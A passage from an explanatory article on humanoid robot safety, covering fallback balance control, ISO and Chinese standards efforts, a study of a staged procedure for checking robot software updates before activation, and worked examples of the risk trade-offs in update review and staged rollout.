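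Kneeling or sitting down before switching off would be safer, but the robot needs power, working motors and balance software to do it, so the balance software becomes part of the fallback. Runtime assurance works best when engineers can keep the trusted controller simple and leave it unchanged while they update everything else, but keeping a humanoid upright after a bump is much harder than braking in a straight line. If the maker retrains a neural network used for balance, the update changes the fallback too.

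Existing standards don't fill this gap. The third edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025), treats a robot as an incomplete machine. This makes sense because much of the danger depends on the tool and workplace that someone else supplies. But the standard excludes healthcare robots, household products and service robots that the public can approach.

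Another standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American industry body A3, expected it to be published in about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They found it hard to define a humanoid by its arms and legs, so they grouped robots that may fall if they lose power, including four-legged ones.

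ISO 25785-1 was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO (2025), and ISO has since listed it as a committee draft under review. Some trade articles wrongly describe it as published in 2025.

Even the finished standard will apply only in industrial settings. A humanoid in a care home is closer to the scope of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, whose new edition was still awaiting publication in September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) notes that the same humanoid may need to meet different standards on a production line and as a service robot. When a buyer moves it from one setting to the other, the change matters legally as well as physically.

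China plans to move faster, with a draft guideline that proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the industry ministry opened the draft for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The standards would cover subjects such as testing, capability grades, safety governance and unique identifiers for robots. An identifier linked to a record of software versions would help investigators find out which software a robot was running at the time of an accident.

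The number of standards is a poor measure of progress, because one good standard on falls would matter more than dozens on terminology. The ministry also wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, well before its deadline for the standards.

### Testing an update before it takes control

Whatever the law requires, a maker needs a practical way to decide whether a particular update is safe enough to install. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested one on a simulated robot arm with three replaceable skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. A new version of a skill goes through five steps:

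1. **Compatibility checks.** Software checks whether other programs can still use the skill, whether the existing safety rules still cover it, whether its behaviour has changed for the worse, and whether the robot can still recover if it fails.
2. **Sandbox.** The new version runs in isolated tests, with disturbances such as noisy sensor readings.
3. **Shadow mode.** The new version receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old one controls the robot.
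4. **Activation.** The new version takes over if its results meet fixed thresholds.
5. **Monitoring and rollback.** If the new version performs badly, the software restores the old one.

A runtime monitor alone could miss some bad updates. In the researchers' example, a new grasping skill succeeds more often, but it grips 40% harder and skips a check that the gripper is lined up. The force stays below the limit, so the monitor wouldn't block any single grasp. But the robot behaves abnormally more often, and its recovery procedure had relied on the skipped check.

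The researchers created 14 new versions of each skill, six good and eight deliberately faulty. Initial screening blocked 18 of the 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 good ones. The other six had borderline faults and went on to the later steps.

The researchers then compared three policies over six rounds of updates, repeated 15 times. These are the results from the final round:

| Policy | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations | Episodes with a rule violation |
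| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every update | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Check updates first | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

The 60% is close to the share of faulty versions that the researchers put in the pool (57%), so it doesn't estimate how often real updates are unsafe. The zero is better evidence for the procedure, because the same kinds of fault were available and none got through in any round. Ninety clean rounds would support a failure rate below about 3% by the formula for road miles, if the rounds were independent and real faults resembled the invented ones.

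Installing every update raised average task completion by 7.4 percentage points, while checking updates for safety first raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These averages don't support Qin and colleagues' conclusion that checking preserves most of the benefit of updating. However, the results varied so much between runs that the difference between the two policies could be chance.

Another of their experiments suggests why the benefit was lost. Tested at three levels of strictness, the procedure stopped every faulty update but apparently also rejected 54% to 64% of the good ones, with the highest rate for robots that share space with people. The paper labels these figures "false accepts", but they appear to be false rejections, since it attributes them to stricter thresholds rejecting some good updates.

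Shadow mode caught 40% of the problems detected before activation, and the sandbox had missed all of that 40%. But shadow mode is limited on a physical robot because the old version is in control. Engineers can see what the new version would have done next, but not what would have happened as a result. If the new version would have gripped a cup harder, they can't observe whether the cup would have broken.

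Rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80% of attempts, so a maker shouldn't treat it as a guarantee. A humanoid also can't swap balance controllers at just any moment, because it might be in the middle of a step.

The procedure assumes engineers can replace one skill at a time. In many new robots, a single vision-language-action model handles every skill, so retraining it to grasp better might also change how it places objects. The maker would then have to test every skill after every update. That is possible in simulation, where a check on the arm took only seconds, but would take far longer on real robots in homes.

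### Slow repairs and new faults

Suppose a fault in a fleet of care robots injures one person a month, and the maker has a repair ready. During a three-month review, the existing fault would injure three people. Without the review, suppose there is a 10% chance that the repair introduces a new fault that injures five people a month. If the maker would notice the new fault and reverse the repair within a month, skipping the review would lead to an expected 0.5 injuries from the new fault. If that would take a year, the expected number is six, and a review that reliably caught the fault would be worth the delay.

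The case for fast approval therefore depends on how quickly the maker can detect a bad update, and detection is often the weakest part of the process. Waymo sent a fix for how its cars behave around school buses to every car in under two weeks, but a year later the regulator was still investigating whether the fix had worked.

Regulators could also set different rules for updates that restrict a robot and updates that add a skill. A restriction, such as a lower speed limit or a ban on entering the kitchen, can usually go out at once, as Waymo's restrictions on roads likely to flood did. A new skill can wait, because the delay injures nobody. However, some restrictions can be dangerous too. For example, a humanoid that stops more suddenly may lose its balance.

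Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few robots first. Suppose a new fault injures someone once in 10,000 hours of use, and a maker has 5,000 robots that each work ten hours a day. Updating all of them would cause about 70 injuries in two weeks. Updating only 50 would cause 0.7 on average, but there is about a 50% chance of no injuries in that time, in which case the maker might send the faulty update to the other 4,950.
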